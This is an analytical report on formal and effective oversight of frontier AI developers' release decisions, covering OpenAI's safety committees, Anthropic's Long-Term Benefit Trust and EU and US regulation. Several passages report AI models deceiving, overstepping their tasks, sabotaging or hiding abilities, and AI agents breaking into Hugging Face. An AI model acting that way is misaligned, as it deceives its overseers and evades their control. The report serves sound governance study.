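# Formal and Effective Oversight of Frontier AI Developers' Safety Decisions

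## Release decisions, formal powers and effective powers

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. For each new model, the developer must decide whether to deploy it, delay it, restrict who may use it or withhold it. The chief executive and senior managers (the executive) usually make this release decision. Overseers are the bodies with some power over it, such as boards, committees, trusts, regulators and courts. Charters, contracts and statutes set out what an overseer may do. Many of these texts are public, but they do not show whether a committee could in practice stop a launch that the chief executive wanted.

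### How a release decision is made

Developers tie release decisions to a safety framework, a set of published rules. If a model has a certain dangerous capability, the rules require certain safeguards before the developer goes further. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI's capacity to speed up AI research. In each area, the concern is severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

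Each area has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model at the High level significantly increases an existing risk, and OpenAI may not deploy it until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" that risk. A model at the Critical level creates an unprecedented route to severe harm, and safeguards are also required during development. In cybersecurity, a model is High if it automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, and Critical if it finds unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and builds working attacks on them without human help. The 2025 text calls for a halt to further development at the Critical level until OpenAI has specified what safeguards would be adequate.

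The sequence begins with automated evaluations, for which staff set warning scores in advance. To approximate what a determined attacker could get out of the model, they test a version that seldom refuses and give it the best available tools. They treat the result as a lower bound on what the model can do. In August 2026, OpenAI's preliminary results for a model named Astra were strong enough that the company could not rule out the Critical level. It paused work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, as Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached the Critical threshold, making it the first model the company had placed at that level.

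Test results go into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), a group of OpenAI leaders from several parts of the company. The SAG judges whether the model has crossed a threshold and can ask for deeper study, including work by outside experts. If the model has crossed a threshold, the SAG also reads a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways harm could occur, the protection against each, the evidence that the protection works, and the remaining risk. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* lists the possible recommendations: approve deployment, evaluate further, or strengthen the protections.

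Leadership, defined in OpenAI's framework as the chief executive or a person the chief executive designates, then makes the final decision on whether to launch and accepts any remaining risk. Leadership also appoints the SAG's chair and members, who serve one-year terms. It can decide without the SAG, which under the framework has no ability to "filibuster".

The Safety and Security Committee (SSC), a committee of the board of OpenAI's nonprofit, sits above the executive. The committee can review decisions and call for reports, and the board may reverse a decision or order a different course. OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* adds that the committee can delay a release until safety concerns are resolved. But the Preparedness Framework does not require the committee's consent for a launch, so a launch proceeds if the committee does nothing. OpenAI's later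 *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) does not require that consent either. Under it, a model must pass one safety review to move from research to use by employees and another to move from there to the public, but the company's determinations only "may be reviewed" with the SAG and overseen by the SSC.

Leadership also decides on changes to the framework after the SAG reviews them, just as it decides on launches. Under the earlier version, as OpenAI described it in February 2025, the company could deploy only models that scored "medium" or below once safeguards were in place. Under the April 2025 version, the test is whether safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk, and OpenAI may adjust them, under conditions, if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protection. Scoring under the old rule also involved judgement, but the newer wording leaves more to the judgement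 of whoever applies it. By August 2026 OpenAI was preparing another version, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is meant to satisfy California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It sets a lower threshold for the harms it covers than the Preparedness Framework does, such as a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, and commits OpenAI not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable. For the details of who decides on deployment, it refers to the appendix of the Preparedness Framework, which leaves the decision to OpenAI's leadership. The law gives regulators and courts some power to enforce the commitment, but leadership still decides how to apply it.

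Outside bodies can also act after something has gone wrong. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, as ITPro reported in *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleged about 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", including a break-in by OpenAI's AI agents at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Such a lawsuit can change how a developer behaves afterwards, but it can't prevent the decision that prompted it.

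A model can also do damage before release. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. An overseer with power over launches may have none over training or over employees' use of an unreleased model. Pauses in training and in internal use therefore need their own names, and the power to stop one activity is not evidence of the power to stop another.

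### Nonprofit control and the public benefit corporation

In an ordinary company, shareholders elect the directors, who hire and dismiss the chief executive. Shareholders mostly want the company to make money, so a safety committee has little basis for insisting on an expensive delay. Frontier developers have used two legal forms to change this.

Under nonprofit control, a nonprofit holds the rights that govern a for-profit company, most importantly the right to choose its directors. A nonprofit has no shareholders and may not pay out profits to owners. The nonprofit's board must serve a stated purpose, so final formal authority over the company rests with people legally bound to that purpose.

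A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. The form protects directors who accept a lower profit for the sake of that purpose, but does much less to compel them to do so. A board that weighs safety against revenue and chooses revenue has still done the required weighing, and the form by itself doesn't create a body above the board that could object.

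A developer can combine the PBC form with a nonprofit parent. Anthropic is a PBC with no nonprofit parent, though a trust without a financial stake in the company elects part of its board. OpenAI has had both forms since its restructuring in October 2025. O'Brien (2025), in *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel*, describes the new PBC as "technically under the control" of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation. OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware go further than the PBC form does, because they include a promise that safety and security decisions come before financial considerations. The SSC belongs to the foundation, so its authority over the company depends on whether the foundation actually controls the company.

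O'Brien was right to add the qualifier "technically". Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI policy nonprofit Encode and a critic of OpenAI, told him that the commitments could matter a great deal if board members took them seriously, or could be "just the words on paper". Calvin thought it was too early to know which.

### Formal power, effective power and the gap between them

Formal (de jure) power is what a charter, contract, statute or court rule entitles an overseer to do. Effective (de facto) power is what the overseer can make happen when the executive would prefer otherwise. The executive's preference is central to this definition because a committee needs no power to get what the chief executive already wants. The gap is the difference between an overseer's formal and effective power.

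A committee's power is easier to assess when divided into five acts that an overseer may perform than when judged as a whole.

| Act | Formal power: the overseer is entitled to | Effective power: against the executive's wishes, the overseer can |
|---|---|---|
| Being told | Receive test results and notice of a planned release | Obtain the results that matter, early enough to act on them |
| Questioning | Demand reports and put questions to staff | Get a true answer and recognise a poor one |
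| Delaying | Postpone a release until the developer meets a condition | Hold the date while investors, customers and staff press for a launch |
| Halting | Forbid a release or order a withdrawal | Keep the model out of use, with staff carrying out the order |
| Removing the executive | Dismiss the chief executive, or the directors who could | Make the dismissal last |

When an overseer delays a release, the developer can launch as soon as it has met the condition, whereas a halt lasts until the overseer reverses its decision. A delay with a condition that nobody can meet has the same effect as a halt, so the wording of the condition matters as much as whether the decision is called a delay or a halt.

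The powers also depend on one another. A committee cannot delay a launch that it first learns about from the news. The power to dismiss a chief executive gives the chief executive a reason to answer an overseer's questions properly. That reason is weaker if a dismissal would be reversed, as happened when OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman in November 2023 and he returned within days. Few overseers hold all five powers. A court, for instance, can forbid a release, but it relies largely on the parties to present the facts.

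Two invented cases show that the gap runs in both directions.

In a hypothetical case, a developer's charter lets a four-member safety committee veto any release. The company's testers find that in 6 of 50 trials the new model completes an attack that the safety framework treats as disqualifying. Managers rerun the trials with a filter switched on, find that the attack succeeds less often, and tell the committee that the model "passed with mitigations". Hearing nothing alarming, the committee lets the launch go ahead. It had the formal power to halt the launch, but its effective power was close to zero because it never saw the result that would have led it to use the veto. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) also depends on management for information. According to OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices*, company leadership briefs the SSC on safety evaluations, even though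 the SSC reviews leadership's decisions.

Suppose a developer employs a security researcher to advise on launches but gives her no vote. Two days before a release, she writes that she does not trust the tests. The engineers who would run the launch respect her and refuse to proceed, and the company's largest customer asks whether she has signed off. The chief executive, who wanted to ship, postpones the release for six weeks. The researcher had the effective power to delay a release, although her formal power was only to advise. That effective power is fragile because it depends on her reputation and on other people's willingness to back her, and the chief executive may later replace her.

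The SAG's effective power could be greater or less than its formal power. Leadership appoints its members and can bypass them, which suggests that an objection may carry little weight. But OpenAI commits to documenting the SAG's decisions and reasoning, and employees may ask for a summary of its recommendation. Overriding the group would therefore leave a record that colleagues can read, which gives the chief executive a reason not to override it. The text alone cannot show which effect is stronger.

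### A safe outcome is not proof of power

In September 2026 OpenAI dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said that the model had done poorly on alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. It was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to overstep its task. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for the decision, which he calls "seemingly unilateral", but objects to a private company making it. He argues that having the best model on the market is profitable, so a competitor facing the same results might launch.

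His objection can be narrowed to a point about evidence. Suppose OpenAI's executive had decided for itself to hold the model back. The model would then stay back whether the SSC had an unbreakable veto or no power at all, so an observer could not infer the SSC's power from the outcome. The cancelled launch is good evidence about the executive's judgement that month. To assess the SSC's power, an observer has to ask who could have stopped the launch, and by which of the five acts, if the chief executive had wanted to go ahead.

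A bad outcome also does not prove that the overseer lacked power. A committee with every power it needs may misjudge the evidence and allow the release of a dangerous model. That committee would need better members or better advice, whereas one that objected and was overruled would need stronger powers. The most informative cases are open disagreements between the executive and the overseer. Few are publicly known, partly because boards meet in private and partly because an executive who expects a refusal may never make the request.

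Direct evidence of effective power is scarce, so it has to be estimated in stages. The first stage is to examine the written powers of company safety boards, then the powers of regulators and courts and how they have used them. Democracy indices, which rate countries on both their laws and their governments' conduct, offer a method for separating law from practice. The next stage is to check whether a board gets the information it needs, has its own staff and is independent of the executive. Its record of vetoes and delays comes after that, including what an empty record can mean, along with the audits and scorecards that outsiders have produced. Scoring a board makes sense only after these stages, with separate scores for formal and effective power so that the gap between them stays visible.

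## Listing the formal powers of company safety boards

A safety board's written powers are usually spread across several documents, and a company's own summary may omit some of the powers, so the first step is to collect the originals. For an American developer, these are the certificate of incorporation (the founding document filed with the state), the bylaws, the board resolution that set up the committee, any contracts between the company and its parent, agreements with public authorities, and the safety framework. A company that sells shares to the public must also publish a prospectus, which describes who controls it.

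For each document, the reader should note the version's date and whether the full text or only a description is public. A description by the company or its lawyers is useful but selective. The reader can then ask the same seven questions about every body.

| Item | Question to answer from the documents |
|---|---|
| Scope | Does the body oversee training, internal use, release, withdrawal, or only some of these? |
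| Trigger | Does a review start with a test result, a planned launch, a request from management or the body's own decision? |
| Information | What must the company hand over, to whom and when? |
| Strongest power | Which is the furthest step the body may take: being told, questioning, delaying, halting or removing the executive? |
| Silence | If the body does nothing, does the launch go ahead or wait? |
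| Appointment and removal | Who chooses the members, and who can dismiss them? |
| Amendment and enforcement | Who can change these rules, and who can go to court if someone breaks them? |

If no public document answers a question, the reader should record "unknown" rather than zero, because an unpublished clause may grant the board a strong power.

The effect of a committee's silence is easy to overlook. Suppose two companies each give a committee the right to "approve" launches. The first company needs the committee's signature to launch, while the second can launch unless the committee objects within five days. If neither committee meets, the first company's launch is blocked and the second's goes ahead. Both companies could truthfully tell the public that their committee approves launches.

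### The Safety and Security Committee, clause by clause

The most detailed public text on OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) is a memorandum of understanding between OpenAI and the California Attorney General (2025), dated 27 October 2025. Paragraphs 8 to 11 cover the committee. In the memorandum, OpenAI made commitments and the Attorney General agreed not to object to the company's restructuring. Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, secured parallel commitments, which appear in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

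Under paragraph 8, the directors of OpenAI's public benefit corporation (PBC) must consider only the mission when they deal with safety and security issues. The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. The directors may not consider the financial interests of stockholders "or any other interest".

The duty applies only to "safety and security issues", which the memorandum does not fully define, so a director could treat a launch date as a commercial matter. But paragraph 8 expressly includes all actions and decisions of the SSC's members, so the committee can probably bring a launch under the mission-only rule by acting on it. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), written by lawyers and a former OpenAI employee who had campaigned against the original plan, welcomes the duty but criticizes it for not clearly covering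 decisions such as lobbying. Paragraph 8 also applies to directors, while OpenAI's Preparedness Framework gives the launch decision to the chief executive.

Paragraph 9 makes the SSC a committee of the nonprofit. Its authority comes partly from the written consent, a resolution that the nonprofit's board passed on 15 September 2024. This resolution lets the committee oversee and review safety processes for "model development and deployment". The nonprofit and the PBC must also sign a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the PBC's actions on safety and security.

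"Effective" in this clause appears to mean that the right should have the same result as approval, whatever legal form the contract uses. The right is still a formal power. The clause leaves open whether a launch could go ahead if the committee stayed silent, which the contract would settle. A true approval right would require the committee's consent before any launch. But the right must also be "consistent with current practice prior to the Recapitalization", and OpenAI's framework at that time did not require that consent, so the clause may give the committee only a right to object.

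Under paragraph 10, the chair must be a director of the nonprofit and may not sit on the PBC's board. The chair may attend all meetings of the PBC's board and its committees as a nonvoting observer. The chair also receives all the information that the PBC's directors regularly receive, and anything else they receive about AI safety and security. Zico Kolter, a computer science professor, was chair at the time of the restructuring.

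This right to information depends on what management tells the PBC's board. If managers keep a worrying test result from the directors, paragraph 10 does not entitle the chair to it either. Only the chair has this right, so other members must get the information from him or rely on another clause.

Paragraph 13, which is outside the clauses on the SSC, partly fills this gap. The PBC must give the nonprofit reasonable access to its staff, research, models and tools, free of charge. If the two disagree about what the nonprofit reasonably needs to support its mission, the nonprofit's board has the final say, and the PBC cannot end the arrangement without the nonprofit's written consent. On paper, the nonprofit could insist that a PBC engineer explain a test to the committee, but someone on the committee would first need to know that the test existed. Whether the committee has enough staff of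 its own to ask is separate from its written rights.

Under paragraph 11, the SSC can require safeguards, "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even when OpenAI's risk thresholds would permit the release. This matters because management writes the thresholds. The chief executive cannot defeat the committee's objection by showing that the model passed every test in the framework, and management cannot reduce the committee's power by loosening the framework.

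Paragraph 11 explicitly covers halting a release, but not halting a training run, stopping employees from using an unreleased model or withdrawing a model already on the market. The power to require "mitigation measures" might cover some of these, and the written consent extends to development, so the power over training and internal use is uncertain.

### Appointment, amendment and the missing documents

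The memorandum sets conditions for the SSC's chair but no procedure for choosing its other members. A board normally appoints its own committees, so the nonprofit's board probably chooses and removes these members. The memorandum also has no rule on who chooses the nonprofit's directors.

The nonprofit's control over the PBC is better documented. Under paragraph 2, only the nonprofit's board can appoint the PBC's directors, and it can also remove them. The nonprofit keeps this control as long as it holds the Class N stock, a special class of shares that only it can decide to give up. Under paragraph 7, the PBC needs the nonprofit's written approval to change the mission clause, amend its corporate governance guidelines or create new shares that vote on directors.

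Other shareholders can remove PBC directors too. Not For Private Gain found in the PBC's certificate of incorporation that a two-thirds vote of shareholders can remove a director, though the other shareholders may not remove more than one-third of the board in any twelve months. The nonprofit held 26 percent of the shares after the restructuring, too few to block such a vote alone. If every share voted and the nonprofit opposed the removal, about nine-tenths of the remaining shares would have to support it. That fraction would fall if new share issues diluted the nonprofit's holding.

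The SSC's own powers are easier to change than the mission. The nonprofit must give the California Attorney General at least 21 days' written notice of a change in the PBC's mission or in who controls it. Paragraph 11 requires "advance notice" of a material change to the SSC's authority but sets no number of days. The memorandum does not require the Attorney General's consent to either kind of change. Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, where either party can enforce the agreement. Committee members are not parties, so a member whose objection management had ignored would have to rely on the nonprofit, the Attorney General or the approval contract.

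Two of the documents that define the committee's powers were not public after the restructuring. The written consent of September 2024 was still unpublished in November 2025, when Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to release it. The approval contract goes to the Attorney General, and the memorandum does not require OpenAI to publish it. Together, they probably answer the questions about triggers and silence. In *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, makes the broader complaint that outsiders struggle to judge how well such a company is governed because the law requires so little disclosure.

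### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has power over the company's board rather than its models. It has places for five trustees with no financial stake in the company. The Trust holds a special class of shares, Class T stock, which carries almost no claim on profits but lets the trustees elect and remove some of Anthropic's directors. In 2023, Anthropic announced a plan for the Trust to choose a growing number of directors, reaching a majority of the board within four years. According to Anthropic, its appointees became a majority in April 2026, when the Trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis.

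The Trust influences releases indirectly. The trustees choose directors, the directors oversee the chief executive, and the chief executive and staff decide what happens to a model. If the trustees thought a planned launch was reckless, they could tell the directors so and replace the directors they had appointed. They have no written power to stop the launch themselves. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains, based on the company's 2026 prospectus, that they also cannot dismiss the chief executive.

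Anthropic intended this distance, saying in 2023 that it did not expect the Trust to intervene in daily decisions or ordinary commercial strategy. The trustees would focus on extreme events and long-range issues, for example by ensuring that managers had reasons to test future models carefully for catastrophic risks instead of rushing to be first to market. The directors would make the important decisions, knowing that the Trust could remove a majority of them.

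The fullest account of the Trust's other rights is *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who drafted those rights as Anthropic's outside counsel. They write that the trustees may ask for any information or resources reasonably appropriate to the Trust's purpose. This seems broader than the right of the SSC's chair, because it doesn't depend on what managers have already told the directors. But Anthropic may withhold material for certain purposes, such as protecting customers' confidential information or avoiding an expense that clearly exceeds the benefit. The trustees also receive advance notice of some major corporate actions. Neither Anthropic nor its lawyers listed model releases among those actions.

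Anthropic's board chose the first trustees. Serving trustees elect later ones, but must first consult the company's directors and chief executive. Each trustee serves for one year, so one who wanted to confront management would need the other trustees' support to stay on. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that the design is "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

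### Is the Trust powerless?

Critics have argued that the Trust can act only as long as stockholders approve, because under its 2023 terms a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. A few large investors might have held enough shares to do this. The threat alone might have been enough, since trustees would have had a reason to avoid offending investors who could strip them of their powers. Critics also noted that the company and certain long-standing groups of stockholders could enforce the trust agreement, but the general public, whose interests the Trust is meant to protect, could not.

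Anthropic addressed this kind of concern when it announced the Trust. It called the Trust an experiment and wanted a way to correct the design if it proved bad. It expected most changes to come by agreement with the trustees and described the stockholder route as a "failsafe". The required supermajority would also rise as the Trust gained power, making changes harder as the stakes grew. Morley and colleagues add that the failsafe protects stockholders against the trustees' actions. That is a reasonable aim, since five people who choose their own successors could also go wrong.

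The reply explains why a failsafe exists, but how much it weakens the Trust depends on the voting threshold, which Anthropic and its lawyers did not give. At 60 percent, a handful of big investors could rewrite the Trust, while at 95 percent, any investor with 6 percent of the votes could block a change. Critics could not tell which was closer to the truth when they first raised the issue, because Anthropic had not published the trust agreement.

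After OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, investors and clients asked Brian Israel, then Anthropic's general counsel, whether the same thing could happen at Anthropic. He said it could not, according to Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. Investors had good reason to want that answer, but the event they feared, a board removing a chief executive, is the strongest step an overseer can take.

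### New terms in the 2026 prospectus

Anthropic filed a prospectus on 26 October 2026 and became a listed company on 19 November. The filing changed the balance between the Trust, the investors and the founders, so accounts of the Trust based only on the 2023 descriptions are out of date.

The seven co-founders, including chief executive Dario Amodei and president Daniela Amodei, now hold a single Class F share through a company called Founder LLC. The share carries 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters, and selling more shares to the public does not reduce that percentage. Each continuing founder has one vote on how to use the share, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Holders of Class A shares, the kind on sale to the public, have the other 49.9 percent of the votes, and the founders own many of those shares too.

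Accounts differ on how many of the board's seven directors the Trust can choose. Stokel-Walker reports that it can appoint and remove four. According to HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, the Trust elects three directly, and the other shareholders, among whom the founders have a majority, elect another three. The Trust nominates the seventh, but appointing or removing that director requires the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are expected to control. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, also calls one of the Trust's seats "trickier" than the rest.

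If the more detailed account is right, the Trust by itself controls three votes out of seven. If the trustees wanted the board to stop a launch and the founders wanted it to go ahead, each side could replace its three directors with people who shared its view. The seventh director would then decide, and the trustees could not replace that director without the committee's agreement.

Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, sits on the nominating committee, which limits the Trust's choice of the seventh director. Nasdaq normally requires listed companies to have independent nominating committees, but exempts any "controlled company". The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic qualifies because of the Trust's power over the board. The Trust's formal control over the board therefore gave Anthropic the legal basis for putting Amodei on the committee.

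The investor threat that critics described has probably become smaller. Google and Amazon, two of Anthropic's largest backers, receive Class N shares, which carry no general voting rights. (At OpenAI, Class N is the nonprofit's controlling stock.) But employees other than the founders receive Class E shares, which vote on a few special matters, and thezvi concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. This may be worse for a safety overseer than the old arrangement, because the people able to change the Trust would include the chief executive whose company it oversees and staff who work for him.

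The founders' share is not permanent. According to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*, if fewer than three founders remain in Founder LLC for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day transition begins, after which the Class F and Class E shares disappear. The Trust would then have much more influence, but no sooner than about a year and a half after the founders left.

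The prospectus does little to connect the Trust with model releases. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that under the prospectus the trustees have no authority over daily management and strategy. Frazier looked for a rule requiring decisions about dangerous models to go to the board, and told Stokel-Walker that he did not think he had seen one. Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October 2026 were Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The Trust put Narasimhan on the board, so this committee may be the trustees' most direct way to influence a release decision. The committee's charter would show whether it can delay a launch or only discuss one.

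### Comparing the developers' internal bodies

The seven questions show how the bodies differ. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) is a useful third case because it is closest to the launch and has the least formal power.

| Item | OpenAI: Safety and Security Committee | OpenAI: Safety Advisory Group | Anthropic: Long-Term Benefit Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Safety and security in development and deployment | Dangerous capabilities and the safeguards against them | Membership of the board |
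| Trigger | Unknown | A report on a model's test results | None for releases; notice of some major corporate actions |
| Information | Chair receives what the PBC's directors receive; nonprofit has access to staff and models | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | May request what its purpose reasonably requires; company may withhold some |
| Strongest power | Halt a release | Recommend | Elect and remove directors |
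| Silence | Unclear: the approval contract would settle it | Leadership can decide without it | Launch goes ahead |
| Appointment and removal | Probably the nonprofit's board | OpenAI's leadership | Serving trustees, after consulting the company |
| Amendment | Probably the nonprofit's board, with notice to the California Attorney General | OpenAI's leadership | Trustees together with stockholders, or stockholders alone with a large enough majority (2023 terms) |

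OpenAI's SSC has the strongest written power over a particular model. Anthropic's Trust can change the membership of the company's board, which the SSC cannot do. But the SSC is part of OpenAI's nonprofit board, which also has this power over the PBC's board. OpenAI's nonprofit therefore has more formal power over its company than the Trust has over Anthropic.

For Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, which have neither a nonprofit parent nor a trust that elects directors, the safety framework is the main document to read. In the frameworks they published in 2025, Google DeepMind relied on internal councils, Microsoft on the executives in charge of its AI governance programme, Meta on a leadership team, and xAI on employees responsible for particular risks. All of these people work for the company, so under the definitions used here they belong to the executive or answer to it. Each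 company's ordinary board of directors can overrule them, but its members do not have the mission-only duty on safety that OpenAI's directors have.

### How the executive can change its own rules

The power to enforce a safety framework is weaker if executives can rewrite the framework, so the last of the seven questions applies to the framework as well as to the body that oversees it. OpenAI's leadership can rewrite its Preparedness Framework, and Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, shows that a single revision can remove a lot.

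In earlier versions of the policy, Anthropic pledged to pause if its safeguards were not adequate for the models it was developing. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies more on published safety plans and regular risk reports.

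Anthropic's main reason was that if it stopped alone while others carried on, developers with weaker safeguards would set the pace, and the world might be no safer. This idea goes back to the company's founders, who, according to Morley and colleagues, believed Anthropic could lead on safety only if it also led in technology and sales. In thezvi's reading, the company took a similar position in its prospectus, that it will accept outside evaluators on its own but will slow down only with the rest of the industry.

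The reasoning has some force. A pause by one company would not remove the danger if a rival released an equally capable model a month later, and a company that fell behind would lose influence over how others behave. But Anthropic could have reasoned the same way when it made the pledge. A promise to pause is useful mainly when a company would lose a lot by pausing, which happens when competition is close, and the new condition removes the promise in those circumstances. Anthropic also judges for itself whether its lead is significant.

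thezvi makes a related criticism of the prospectus, in which he thinks Anthropic plays down both the danger of AI and its own willingness to pay real costs for safety. A prospectus is a document for investors, so its tone is weak evidence of how managers would act in an emergency. In it, Anthropic also warns investors that its public purpose may lead it to delay or abandon opportunities, as NDTV Profit notes. The warning tells investors that Anthropic may choose caution, but nothing in it obliges the company to do so.

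The Trust did not prevent the revision, but this is poor evidence about its current power, because in February 2026 the directors it had appointed were not yet a majority of the board and may have agreed with the change. A better test would be a later revision that the Trust's directors opposed and the founders wanted.

When a company drops a pledge, its overseers also lose a standard they could hold it to. Before version 3.0, a director who doubted Anthropic's safeguards could point to a published promise and ask why the company was not keeping it. Afterwards, the director would first have to argue about whether the company's lead was large enough. This is less of a problem for the SSC because paragraph 11 lets it halt a release that OpenAI's thresholds permit, but the committee would still have to defend a stricter standard than the one management had published.

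Anyone who lists a board's formal powers should keep old versions of the company's safety framework, compare them, and record the date of each revision alongside the dates of major test results and launches. If a company loosens a rule shortly after a model has come close to breaking it, the overseer has reason to ask who proposed the change and who approved it.

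## Comparing regulators' powers with what they have done

Regulators' powers are easier to look up than those of company safety boards because they come from published law. It is harder to tell whether a regulator can use those powers against a developer that objects. It helps to ask whether the regulator can stop a release or only penalize the developer afterwards, what it may demand to see, what it has done so far, and how much staff and time that took.

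How long a regulator takes matters because developers replace their models quickly. In 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. A regulator that takes a year to judge one of these models will finish after the company has replaced it.

### The European Commission's powers over models

The European Commission, the European Union's executive arm, has the strongest written powers of any AI regulator in Europe or the United States. The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, but the Commission, acting through its AI Office, could enforce them only from 2 August 2026.

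A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass a set amount of training computation, so the Commission may learn about a model before training ends. The Commission can then demand documents and information. If it still has doubts, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts, who may get access to the source code. It can also require the developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw the model from the market.

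A developer that refuses any of these demands or gives misleading answers can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million.

Developers do not need the Commission's approval to launch a model, so any restriction it imposes will normally come after the launch. The Commission must also hear the developer before imposing a fine, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel or change the fine. OpenAI's subsidiary OpenAI Ireland Limited is the company answerable to the Commission. Its directors oversee systemic risk for EU purposes under the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI wrote to meet its legal duties. OpenAI also commits to considering every six months whether to update its report on its most capable models.

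So far the Commission has used the early steps. It issued its first binding requests for information within five months of gaining the power to enforce them. These requests are evidence that it can question a developer, but not that it would take a popular model off the market over the objections of the developer, its customers and perhaps the US government. The developers' answers will show whether it gets the facts it needs. A shortage of staff may also limit the Commission. The AI Office reported more than 125 employees in 2025, but many of them worked on research funding and industrial policy. The Commission can appoint outside experts, which helps if the office has people who can judge their work.

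### American state laws on published safety plans

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and it forbids misleading statements about compliance. The developer chooses most of the rules. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, calls this a low floor because a company adopts a plan of its choice and may change it, as long as it doesn't break the plan or lie about it.

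SB 53 gives no official the power to delay a launch. Developers must publish a report on a new model by the time they deploy it, but no official has to read the report first. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Only the Attorney General can sue under the act, for up to $1 million per violation. A company with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in about $55 million a day, so the penalty alone would give it little reason to postpone an important launch.

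New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature's original version would have forbidden a developer to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that dropped this ban and brought the act closer to SB 53. New York kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which is shorter than SB 53's, and set up an office in its Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

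Illinois's SB 315 goes beyond both by requiring audits. An auditor could find that a company had not followed its framework even if no employee had complained and no accident had happened. The audits don't start until 2028, so there is no record of them to assess yet.

Two California bills from the 2025–26 session dealt with outside checks on AI, but neither, as proposed, would have let a state official block a model's release. As first proposed, SB 813 would have let the state designate private organisations to certify AI models, and would have given developers of certified models some protection in lawsuits over injuries. That protection would give developers a reason to seek certification, but also to prefer a lenient certifier. AB 1405, as proposed, would have created a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct.

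### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

A complaint from February 2026 shows how SB 53 works when a company and its critics read a framework differently. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI wrote in the model's safety report that it had no definitive evidence the model had reached that level, and that the classification was a precaution.

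Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports the Midas Project's argument that OpenAI's launch of the model broke SB 53, which obliges developers to follow their own frameworks. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework calls for special safeguards at the High level in cybersecurity, in case the model deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. OpenAI had classified the model as High but did not appear to have put those safeguards in place before the launch.

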